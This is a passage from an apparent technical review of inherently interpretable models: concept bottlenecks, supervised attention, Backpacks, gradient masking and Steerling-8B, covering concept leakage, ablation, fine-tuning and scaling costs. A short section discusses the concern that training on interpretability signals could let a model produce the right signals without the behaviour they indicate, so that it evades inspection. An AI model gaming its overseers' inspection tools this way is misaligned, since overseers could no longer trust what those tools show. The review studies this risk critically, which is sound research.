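| ViT-Large | 83.6% → 87.2% | 68.0% → 73.1% | 94.3% → 95.8% |
| Swin | 82.3% → 83.4% | 67.8% → 69.7% | 92.8% → 93.0% |

The extra scales clearly helped ViT-Large on birds and animals, but the gains with the other backbones were small. Swin already has some of the properties of a convolutional network, which may be why it gained less. On the kidney scans, the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs.

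The measure used for birds and animals counts only annotated pixels, so a model that marked the whole photograph as "wing" would find 100% of them. Sinha and colleagues note that their maps include some extra background. The kidney measure does penalise false marks, but the evidence for an improvement is weakest there.

They also report that the attention maps survive rotation, flipping and cropping, but illustrate this with a few pictures and give no overall score. Users can correct the concepts of a misclassified image, but only concepts that have no location, so they cannot correct the model when it marks the wrong part of a wing.

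### Medical concepts beside the backbone's features

Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) also start from a vision transformer in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, but their concepts are outputs of a linear layer placed after the transformer. They don't supervise any attention weights.

As in Sun and colleagues' text classifier, a language model suggests the concepts and an embedding model scores them, so nobody labels the medical images with concepts. For an eosinophil, a type of white blood cell, GPT-3's suggestions include "a nucleus" and "eosinophilic granules". The researchers remove concept names that are too long, too close to a class name or too similar to one another. CLIP, which places images and texts in a shared vector space, then supplies the scores, and the concept layer learns to reproduce their pattern.

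Unlike in a strict concept bottleneck, the final classifier also receives the backbone's own vector f, because Hu and colleagues want to keep diagnostic information that the concept list misses. The concept values are Wf, so the logits are

Uf + T(Wf) = (U + TW)f,

where U and T are the classifier's weights for the backbone features and the concepts. The right-hand side shows that a classifier could make exactly the same predictions with no weight on the concepts at all. The formula therefore doesn't force the diagnosis to depend on the named units. The researchers do show examples in which correcting a concept changes the diagnosis, including one lung scan, so the trained model gives at least some concepts weight.

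Hu and colleagues are mainly concerned with stability, because a change to an image that a doctor would barely notice can alter which concepts the model ranks highest. If three of the top five concepts remain after such a change, the overlap is 0.6. To increase the overlap, they add random noise to the input, then restore it with a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise, before computing the concepts. They repeat this several times. The random noise is meant to swamp the small harmful change, and the diffusion model removes both. Hu and colleagues prove that enough noise guarantees a minimum overlap for changes up to a given size.

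The experiments measure how far the whole list of concept values moves, as a fraction of its original length. The table shows the results when an attack could change each pixel by up to 10 steps on the usual scale of 255:

| Images | Concept bottleneck | Fused model, no protection | Fused model with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Lung scans (Covid19-CT) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
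| Blood cells (BloodMNIST) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Retinal scans (OCT2017) | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Denoising helped a great deal with skin lesions and moderately with blood cells. On lung scans, the protected model was hardly more stable than the ordinary bottleneck, and its concept values still moved by 71% of their original length. Without protection, fusing in the backbone features made the concepts less stable on three of the four datasets.

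Stability doesn't show whether a concept has the right name. A unit called "eosinophilic granules" could be stable even if it responded to the colour of the stain. CLIP supplied the labels, so checking the name would require cell images annotated by a specialist.

### Slots without names

One can also let training choose the concepts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, give their model, BotCL, a fixed number of empty slots. It uses a convolutional backbone rather than a transformer, but each slot finds its place in the image through attention. If aₘ is the slot's attention at position m, its activation is

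t = tanh(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …).

The activation is close to zero when the slot matches nothing, and the classifier takes only these activations as input. In the Concept Transformer, by contrast, every patch must divide all its attention among the listed concepts, even if it shows none of them.

Training uses only class labels. One loss term makes activations similar for images of the same class and different across classes. Other terms keep the slots distinct from one another and encourage each slot to pick out similar-looking regions across images. Another pushes activations towards 0 or 1.

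In bird photographs, one slot came to highlight the yellow head of the yellow-headed blackbird. When Wang and colleagues switched it off and searched for the most similar photographs, more black-headed birds appeared among the results. They also asked 30 people per slot to choose phrases describing the highlighted regions. In 87% of the responses, people found something consistent to describe, compared with 95% for regions marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose the same phrase 53% of the time, close to the 60% for hand-marked regions.

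Artificial images with known shapes allowed a stricter test. With 15 slots, BotCL scored 0.93 out of 1 for how completely its slots covered the five relevant shapes. It scored only 0.74 for purity, because one slot often covered several shapes, while simple clustering of the backbone's features scored 0.98. BotCL could classify well without giving each shape its own slot, so someone who needs a slot for "black wing" may not get one.

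### Concept maps from an image generator

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) obtained maps for named concepts without training anything. It used Flux, a diffusion transformer that generates images from text prompts. Flux processes prompt tokens and image patches together, so a user can add tokens for words such as "dragon" and "sky" and run them through the weights that normally handle the prompt. The added tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image and the prompt do not attend to them, so the picture stays the same.

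At each layer, the method multiplies the attention output at every patch by the attention output of each concept token. A softmax over the concepts then shows which concept fits each patch best. For photographs, Helbling and colleagues first add noise, since the model is designed for noisy input, and average the maps over the last 10 of 18 layers.

They evaluated the maps by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. On 4,276 photographs, each with one main object, the maps scored 71.0%, compared with 59.9% for maps made from Flux's own attention weights. On photographs with several kinds of object, the scores were 51.4% and 27.0% respectively. In Flux, then, the outputs of attention layers locate concepts better than the attention weights, which have been the subject of most of the dispute over attention.

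In the single-object test, the researchers specified which object was present, so the method only had to locate it. The maps also don't show whether Flux uses this information to draw a dragon, or which heads supply it. Still, the result weakens one reason for supervising attention, since someone who only wants to locate a familiar object may not need a specially trained model. The Concept Transformer, however, provides a fixed and readable path from each named concept to the predicted class.

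### Is there a head for "black wing"?

None of these models dedicates a backbone head to a single concept. The Concept Transformer and ASCENT-ViT supervise attention in a module after the backbone, and every head in that module spreads its attention over many concepts. ASCENT-ViT separates concepts that have a location in the image from the rest, but "wing" and "beak" still share an attention matrix.

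Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, come closer to giving each concept its own place inside a transformer. Their model, MuCIL, takes the text vector of each concept name as an extra token and processes these tokens with the image patches in a stack of transformer layers. One loss keeps each concept's original text vector recoverable from its output vector, and another trains a shared detector to predict from the output vector whether the image shows the concept. The model can also locate concepts in the image without being trained to do so. Each named concept has its own token position, but all the tokens share the same attention heads.

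The closest example using existing heads is the set of ten supervised localization heads in the vision-language model Qwen3.5-4B. Their target changed between photographs, from a kite in one to something else in the next, so they carry a relation between words and regions rather than a concept such as "kite". Su and colleagues link particular heads to particular concepts, but they look for those heads after training.

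The bird photographs have enough labels to try the missing experiment. Researchers could train a head in the middle of the backbone so that the image's summary token attends through it to black wings. An ordinary head's attention weights always add up to one, so they would also need to give the head a default target for birds without black wings, such as the summary token itself. They would have to constrain the head's value vectors separately, because a loss on attention weights does not constrain them.

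## Do the assigned parts carry their concept and nothing else?

If researchers trained a head to carry the concept "black wing", they would still need to check that the name fits. A component's name fits fully only if the component responds only to its concept, no other part of the network carries that concept, and the model's output depends on the component. A component can have any of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

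### Three tests on one neuron

A hypothetical "sport" neuron in the middle of a language model is tested on 1,000 hand-labelled passages, 200 of them about sport. It counts as firing when its activation passes a chosen threshold.

| Passages | Neuron fires | Neuron does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sport (200) | 180 | 20 |
| Other (800) | 90 | 710 |

Recall is the share of sport passages on which the neuron fires, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of firings that are on sport passages, here 180 out of 270, or 67%. The other 90 firings have some other cause, which reading those passages may reveal. If 60 of them are about elections, which also have races and defeats, "contests" might be a better name for the neuron. The California dimension had the same fault, since it also promoted Oregon and Texas.

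The neuron fires on about 11% of passages that aren't about sport, so its precision depends on how common sport is in the test. Its precision would be 89% if half the passages were about sport, and about 7% in ordinary text with 1% sport.

Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the neuron. Suppose setting it to zero raises the loss by 0.30 on sport, 0.12 on elections and 0.01 on everything else. The model then uses the neuron mostly for sport, but its firings on elections also affect the output.

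A probe can test whether other neurons also carry information about sport. It is a small classifier trained to recognise sport passages from the other neurons in the layer. If the probe is right 94% of the time on a test set split evenly between sport and other passages, the rest of the network carries information about sport too. Probing later layers requires zeroing the sport neuron first, because otherwise the probe may only detect what that neuron wrote into the residual stream.

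*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the information the probe finds, so this finding is weaker than it looks. Words like "goal" and "referee" already reveal the topic in the input to the first layer, so no training method can prevent a probe from detecting sport in the rest of the network. A fairer test compares the probe with a second one given only the input's word vectors. If the second probe scores 91%, the rest of the network has added little. For removal, it is more useful to measure what the model can still do without the neuron and how quickly it relearns what it lost.

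### Named neurons that carry too much

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a simple way to expose concept leakage. They took the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used and trained ten bottleneck models, each with a single concept neuron for a different clinical finding. One finding alone should predict the severity of arthritis poorly. For comparison, they trained a predictor on the true value of the same finding.

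The bottlenecks were trained in three ways. Joint training uses the task loss and the concept loss together. In sequential training, the concept neuron is trained first, and then a predictor is trained on its output. Independent training fits the predictor on the true concept values and gives it the neuron's output only at test time.

| Training | Average error with one concept | Error with all ten |
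|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one neuron as with ten. With only the neuron for the tenth finding, its error was 0.44, whereas predicting from the true value of that finding gave an error of 0.80, so the neuron must have carried other information about severity. With all ten concepts, the three kinds of bottleneck had nearly the same error, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues note that the result depends on λ, the weight of the concept loss, which they set to the same value as Koh and colleagues did.

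Separate training does not always work, although their results suggest it as a remedy. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect whether a handwritten digit is a four and whether it is a five, on images that contained no fours or fives. They then froze it and trained a second network to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The right answer to both concept questions was always "no", so the second network should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

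The leak occurs because the outputs are probabilities. The "four" unit might give 0.02 for a nine and 0.0001 for a zero. Both mean "not a four", but the difference carries information about the digit's shape. In this experiment, both units' outputs roughly followed the main direction in which the images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Adding unnamed units did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the label was "true" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues assigned named units to only the first two numbers. Predicting the label from the true signs of those two numbers gives an AUC of 0.875, where AUC is the chance that a random "true" example scores higher than a random "false" one. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its named units had also picked up the third number. When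 the researchers added an unnamed unit for the third number, it did not reliably represent that number and sometimes carried information about the other two. Even if a language model has an unsupervised channel for unnamed information, its named units can still carry that information.

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents small differences between probabilities from carrying extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with probabilities and fell to about 50% with rounded values. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts can together describe an image surprisingly well. A layer with thousands of named units could therefore leak a lot of information even if every unit were either 0 or 1.

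### Measuring concept leakage

Later work turns these comparisons into scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit named "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". The paper computes its score by adding concepts one at a time, starting with those least related to the label, and checking at each step whether the learned concepts predict the label better than the true ones do. If they never do, the score is zero.

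*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes extra information about the task from extra information about other concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both in four kinds of concept model, with one training run each:

| Model | Extra information about the task | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
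| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The last model looks almost perfect only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore needs to be checked with an ablation or intervention test. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines leakage in a way that would include both this bypass and the unsupervised channel of a text generator.

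The scores also depend on the method used to estimate information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the choice of classifier affects how stable their measure is. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, where the right answer is known.

Most of this evidence comes from images and artificial data, and it may not carry over directly to language models. In Sun and colleagues' text generator, for example, raising "sport" from 5 to 8 can only add more of the same token scores. The network that predicted odd or even had hidden layers, so it could respond to a small change in a concept in any way that was useful. A linear layer limits how leaked information can affect the output through a single neuron, but it is less limiting when many neurons act in combination.

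### How much Spanish reached the other weights?

In concept leakage, the named part carries information beyond its concept. The opposite problem is leakage into other parameters, where the rest of the network learns what only the named part should carry. Shilov and colleagues measured this second problem in the models where they tried to confine knowledge of Spanish with selective gradient masking.

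They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve of Spanish loss against Spanish tokens seen. They then deleted the reserved slice from a masked model, measured its Spanish loss, and looked up how many tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. Leakage is

equivalent Spanish tokens / unlabelled Spanish tokens seen in training.

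Leakage was about 0.007 when a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled. A data filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the texts it misses train the model in the normal way.

In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage fell consistently as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved slice stayed at one head and 64 neurons per layer and so made up a smaller share of each larger network. But the larger models also trained on more text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the additional text. An eightfold range of small models is also weak evidence for what would happen at several billion parameters.

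The true leakage may be somewhat higher than these figures. Shilov and colleagues simplified the comparison by leaving out the correction to the output scores that they used elsewhere, and the masked model's general weakness may also explain a little of its loss on Spanish.

The Wikipedia experiments suggest one way a concept can leak out of its assigned parts. In some variants, biology articles could also update the matrices through which heads and neurons write to the residual stream. These variants were better at other subjects, but at any given level of general performance, they kept more knowledge of biology.

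### Steerling-8B's four measurements

The most ambitious attempt to build named concepts into a language model is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Like the protein models, it learns to fill in hidden tokens. An automatic annotator labelled its training text with some 33,000 concepts, one short chunk at a time. After the last transformer layer, the model splits the hidden vector into three parts that add up:

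named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The model multiplies each concept's learned vector by that concept's activation. It has about three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. The residual is whatever the concepts do not reproduce.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports four measurements at three stages, including mid-training (a shorter run on selected data) and instruction tuning (which teaches the model to answer requests).

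| Measurement | Better if | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

**Concept loss** compares predicted concepts with the annotator's labels on new text. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the model's activations at the individual tokens have to be combined into one probability:

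1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the activations are 0.5 at two tokens and zero elsewhere, the probability is 0.75. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the label, averaged over all concepts.

A loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it sounds, because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. If each chunk contained 10 of the 33,000 concepts, all equally common, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would have a loss of about 0.003. Precision and recall for individual concepts would be much easier to interpret.

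**Independence loss** measures how strongly the named and unnamed parts vary together by adding up the squared covariances between their entries. It therefore detects only linear relationships, as does the adversary in Sun and colleagues' generator. Guide Labs argues that linear relationships are the relevant kind because the output layer is linear. The loss also depends on scale, so doubling the length of both vectors would make it 16 times as large even though they shared no more information. And because it treats the named concepts as one block, it can't detect whether "sport" also carries information about politics.

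**Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts and not from the residual, using absolute values:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|).

The concept contribution includes the unnamed concepts in full. If the named concepts contributed 0.5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual 1.5, the concept contribution would be 85%, but the named concepts would account for only 5%. The named share alone would be more useful to a user who wants a readable explanation.

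**Known concept alignment** is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name and description match the tokens its vector promotes most. None of the pretraining losses directly optimizes this rating, so it is the most independent of the four measures. However, mid-training added a loss that pushes steered text towards words typical of the concept, which is close to training for a high rating.

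### What improves with scale

Guide Labs also trained smaller models across about a thousandfold range of compute. Some were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens as Steerling-8B does, and others were ordinary next-token predictors. All four measurements improved with compute in both families. Concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, and alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text. This is good evidence that these particular constraints do not become harder to satisfy as models grow, at least up to eight billion parameters.

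The trends don't give precise predictions. A curve based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B after mid-training, while one based on parameters and tokens predicted 0.62. The actual loss was 1.55, better than the first prediction but much worse than the second. Part of the improvement may also come from unusually poor results in the smallest models. With 33,000 named concepts to store, the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

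More training did not always help within a single run. During Steerling-8B's pretraining, the independence loss stayed low until the final third, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Guide Labs blames two training schedules that had reached their hardest settings at the same time. One hid most of the tokens in the text the model had to fill in, and the other made the model rely more on its own concept predictions and less on the labels. The problem had not appeared in the smaller trial runs.

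The measurements all concern the layer after the transformer, so they don't show which heads or neurons inside the transformer carry "sport". They are also averages over thousands of concepts, and such an average can improve even when some of the concepts don't work at all.

### Can training on an explanation spoil it?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* tentatively objects to the whole approach. If a loss aligns a model's activations with labelled concepts, the model could look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post compares this kind of training to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce the right signals without the behaviour they are supposed to indicate.

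For the last step of the computation, Steerling-8B has a good answer. Its concepts add up to the vector that determines the token scores, so raising one concept's activation by δ changes the score of a token by exactly

δ × (concept vector · token vector).

Nothing comes afterwards that could cancel this effect. If a named concept has very little effect on any token, the same formula will show that. The sense vectors of a Backpack also have a fixed effect, because nothing after them could cancel it.

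However, the formula doesn't ensure that the unit's name is accurate. Suppose the "sport" unit multiplies its activation by 0.05 and adds the result to the score of "team". Two match reports contain the same amount of sport, but the activation is 8 for the men's match and 5 for the women's, so the unit contributes 0.40 and 0.25. Both numbers are exact, and setting the unit to zero would remove those amounts from the score. But the difference of 0.15 comes from gender, which the name "sport" doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses a similar example to distinguish causal faithfulness, where the arithmetic is correct, from semantic faithfulness, where the name is correct. It treats concept leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness.

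Steerling-8B's training gives some reason to expect leakage. If the text-prediction loss reaches the concept activations, it trains them to carry any information that helps predict text, as in the jointly trained x-ray models. To prevent this, Guide Labs at first replaced the predicted activations with the labels in the forward pass. It lowered the share of replacements to a half during pretraining and to zero during mid-training, because the finished model runs without labels. From then on, the concept loss trained the named activations to match their labels while the text loss also influenced them. None of the four measurements would detect any resulting leakage. One could test for it with pairs of texts that have the same concept labels but differ in some other respect, such as gender.

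Steering provides a more independent check, and the pretrained model did poorly on it. Guide Labs added a concept's vector to the hidden state in a series of transformer layers and had a language model judge the resulting text. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs associates this failure with less frequent concepts. The output layer's arithmetic was as exact for these concepts as for the others, but the earlier layers did not respond to the added vector, which they had never received in training.

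Guide Labs then trained the model to respond when a concept's vector is added. One new loss rewards the concept's unit for becoming active, and another rewards the model for producing words typical of the concept. After mid-training, the average score for how much of the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the text was more fluent.

The objection is partly right here, because the model was trained to activate a unit whenever someone adds its vector. That activation is therefore weak evidence of whether the unit recognises the concept in ordinary text. The judge's scores are better evidence, since they depend on what the model wrote, but they measure how well the unit controls the output, not whether it detects the concept. In general, if a measurement was also used as a training loss, a good result shows only that training reduced the loss. To check that a unit's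 name is right, we need a test that was not used in training.

### Do other parts compensate after ablation?

Ablation can underestimate what a component does, because later layers may compensate for its absence. For example, someone who deleted the Llama neurons for "an" one at a time might have concluded that the model used none of them.

One way to detect whether later components compensate for a removed one is to compare its direct effect with the total effect of removing it. Suppose the "sport" neuron's output vector adds 0.5 to the score of "team" directly, but zeroing the neuron lowers the score by only 0.2. Later heads and neurons must have made up the other 0.3. To confirm this, one can freeze them at their values from the normal run and zero the neuron again. The score should then fall by the full 0.5.

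In a concept layer just before the output, the direct and total effects on the current token are identical because there are no later layers to respond to a change. The two effects can differ for an assigned head in the middle of a transformer, where later layers can respond. Wang and colleagues zeroed the localization heads in Qwen3.5-4B before supervising them, and measured only the total effect. The result doesn't show how much the other heads compensated, or whether supervision made the model depend more on the localization heads.

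Selective gradient masking trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved slice, but only on texts labelled as non-target. Texts labelled as the target always run with the slice on. When Spanish is the target, the rest of the network is therefore not trained to handle Spanish without the slice, unless some Spanish stories are mislabelled as English. This should make the rest of the network less likely to develop backups for the target topic, though Shilov and colleagues did not test for compensation separately.

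Further training gives the network much more opportunity to compensate than a single forward pass does. In the biology relearning test, the ablated model and the strictly filtered model took equally long to catch up, but the ablated model stayed worse at biology than the filtered one for the first 150 steps (about 39 million tokens of biology).

### Do assigned roles survive fine-tuning?

Guide Labs kept the concept and independence losses on while instruction-tuning Steerling-8B, but the independence loss still rose from 1.546 to 2.863. Either the named and unnamed parts overlapped more or their vectors had grown. Concept contribution and alignment improved slightly at the same time. Guide Labs is unsure why, but suggests that an answer may involve different concepts from the question before it, which would make them harder to predict than in ordinary text, where neighbouring chunks tend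 to be similar. Instruction tuning left out the steering losses, so steering needs to be tested again afterwards.

Someone who fine-tunes a model with no concept labels at all has less protection. Imagine fine-tuning the model with the invented "sport" neuron on messages to a sports shop, then repeating the test on the same 1,000 passages:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on sport passages (of 200) | 180 | 184 |
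| Fires on other passages (of 800) | 90 | 276 |
| Recall | 90% | 92% |
| Precision | 67% | 40% |

The neuron now also fires on orders, refunds and deliveries. It would seem to have improved if it were tested only on sport passages. The tokens it promotes might not reveal the change either, because its output vector could still favour "team" and "goal" after its input vector had changed to match something else.

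The four experts named after brain networks seem to have largely kept their roles through a long stage of ordinary fine-tuning. There is no such result for the biology slice in the Wikipedia model, because Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned that model only after deleting the slice. If the slice were still in place, ordinary fine-tuning on new biology articles would update every weight in the network. Some of the new knowledge might end up in the slice, where the model already handles biology, but nothing would keep the rest out of the other weights. Anyone who plans to delete the slice later should therefore keep the masks on during fine-tuning and repeat the removal test afterwards.

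## What does assigning concepts cost in accuracy and compute?

Few people will want a model with named components if it predicts much worse than an ordinary one, even if each component represents only its assigned concept. Measuring the loss in accuracy requires a comparison model without assigned concepts, and the result depends on what researchers keep equal between the two. The models may have the same number of parameters, and so need about the same memory. They may use the same training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in training, or they may learn from the same data for the same number of steps. Adding named components usually changes at least one of these.

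### Backpacks against transformers

Hewitt and colleagues compared three sizes of Backpack with ordinary transformers. Every Backpack contains a transformer that weights its sense vectors, and the comparison model is a transformer of that size on its own. All six models saw 52 billion tokens of web text in 100,000 steps. In the table, the Backpack's result comes first:

| Parameters (millions) | Perplexity on web text | Final words predicted (LAMBADA) | Grammar test (BLiMP) |
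|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 | 31.5 / 34.4 | 24.7% / 21.3% | 75.6% / 77.8% |
| 100 / 70 | 23.5 / 24.5 | 31.6% / 29.7% | 76.2% / 80.4% |
| 170 / 124 | 20.1 / 20.2 | 37.5% / 34.9% | 76.3% / 81.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on distant context. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

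With equal data and training steps, Backpacks, which use sense vectors, have lower perplexity than the transformers they are compared with, but they also have more parameters (37% more for the largest). A rough estimate suggests that transformers would do better at equal size. Interpolating between the transformers' results, assuming a straight line on logarithmic scales, gives a perplexity of about 21.7 at 100 million parameters, clearly better than the Backpack's 23.5, and about 30.7 at 40 million, compared with the Backpack's 31.5.

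The extra parameters matter less after training, because a word's sense vectors never change and the model can look them up. During training the model has to compute them, and Hewitt and colleagues found that Backpacks also take longer to converge.

The grammar scores are more worrying because the largest Backpack does worse on BLiMP than the smallest transformer, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. The Backpacks' BLiMP scores also hardly improve with size. Their advantage in perplexity shrinks from 8% for the smallest pair of models to 0.5% for the largest. Hewitt and colleagues say they don't know whether Backpacks would remain competitive at larger scales.

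A Backpack also needs many sense vectors per word to predict well, which gives users more vectors to inspect. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized model, perplexity was 38.6 with one vector per word, 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64.

### Text classifiers and generators

Sun and colleagues compared their bottleneck classifier with ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone on the same texts. These are the accuracies with RoBERTa, a small language model:

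| Dataset | Bottleneck, uncorrected concept labels | Bottleneck, corrected labels | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| AG News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| DBpedia | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

With corrected labels, accuracy drops by about half a point at most, but these labels already contain the answer to the main task. With uncorrected labels, accuracy drops by 4 to 5 points on three of the four datasets. This is closer to the accuracy lost by predicting from concepts alone, although the uncorrected labels also describe the texts less accurately.

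Results with other backbones were similar. The corrected bottleneck was at most 1.9 points behind with GPT-2, and 2.3 points ahead on Yelp with Gemma 2 2B (98.6% against 96.3%). The lead with Gemma probably reflects a weak comparison model, since the much smaller RoBERTa reached 97.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

For the text generator, Sun and colleagues had each model write without a prompt and measured the perplexity of the result according to the original Llama 3 8B:

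| Dataset | Full method | No adversary | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 116.2 | 59.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp | 13.0 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 18.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 37.6 | 35.1 | 41.5 |

Sun and colleagues consider the full method and ordinary fine-tuning similar in perplexity, because text that isn't fluent can quickly reach a perplexity of around 500. This does suggest that the generator writes real sentences. But perplexity doubled on Yelp and fell on DBpedia, so the results don't support a single estimate of the method's effect on perplexity. The measure also favours predictable writing, so a model that repeated "the food was great" would score well. The model's perplexity on reviews it had not seen would be easier to interpret, and Hewitt and colleagues made this kind of measurement on web text.

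### The slowdown from gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues convert loss into compute. They trained ordinary models of four sizes on Wikipedia, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted the curve

loss = α × C^(−β),

where C is the training compute. For any other model, they can then look up how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a share of the ordinary model's full training:

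| Training method | Culture, geography and history | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking, after ablation | 95% | 62% |
| Weak filter (no biology) | 110% | 93% |
| Strict filter (no related subjects either) | 115% | 33% |

Measured on general knowledge, selective masking wasted about 5% of the compute, or 6% by another figure in the same paper. Some of this waste is probably unavoidable, because biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens and the model processed them in full without updating the unreserved weights on them.

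The comparison also depends on the baseline. The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they trained for as many steps, with text on other subjects replacing the discarded articles. Selective masking is about 14% behind the weak filter. It also did worse on English in the bilingual model, where its final loss was roughly what a model trained on 99% filtered data had reached after 80% of its training.

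The earlier variant of gradient routing, which masks the gradients of activations, was much less efficient. By the end of training on Wikipedia, its losses were roughly what the weakly filtered model's had been after 20% of training. Shilov and colleagues attribute this to the masks, which block gradients from reaching earlier layers. They ran both methods with reserved slices of the same size, so the earlier variant might do better if tuned separately.

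The complete model was also weak at biology under the strictest masks, knowing about as much as an ordinary model does after 15% of its training. Looser masks and a larger slice raised this to 70%, with almost no loss on other subjects. But after ablation, this version still knew as much biology as an ordinary model does after 12% of its training, compared with 1% under the strictest masks.

### Steerling-8B's scaling experiment

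The accuracy loss and extra compute from assigning concepts might be small in small models but grow with scale. To test this, Guide Labs trained four families of models for *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. One family predicts the next token, and another uses diffusion to fill in hidden tokens. The other two add the concept module to these designs.

For each family, Guide Labs chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model on each. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. Within a budget, mid-sized models do better than very small or very large ones. Guide Labs fitted a curve to find the lowest loss for each budget, then fitted a power law to those four losses.

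The compute budgets include the concept module's own operations, and all runs used the same data. The runs match only approximately in compute, because each could miss its target by up to 15% and the concept models had slightly higher targets.

The fitted exponents imply the following drop in the best loss for every tenfold increase in compute:

| Design | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
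| Next-token prediction | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

Guide Labs calls the effect of adding concepts a "small, fixed per-backbone offset". The offset is a shift in the exponents, so the gap in loss changes with compute, and on these curves models with concepts improve faster. If a small next-token model with concepts had a loss 10% higher than its ordinary counterpart, the difference would be about 3% after a thousandfold increase in compute.

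The faster improvement mostly reflects how much the concept module hurts the performance of the smallest models. Every model stores the same 33,000 concepts, whatever its size. Doubling both the width and the depth of a transformer makes its ordinary layers about eight times larger but only doubles the concept module, so the module takes up most of a very small model and little of a large one. Guide Labs acknowledges that this raises the losses of the smallest models and makes the curves steeper.

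For the same reason, extending the curves very far is unreliable. They would eventually cross, making the concept models better than ordinary ones, and nothing in the method would explain that. Another fit, which includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can reduce, has a similar problem. It puts the minimum for next-token models at 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them, but this minimum should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, which a concept module can't change. The 90% interval for the 1.19 figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so the data barely constrain it.

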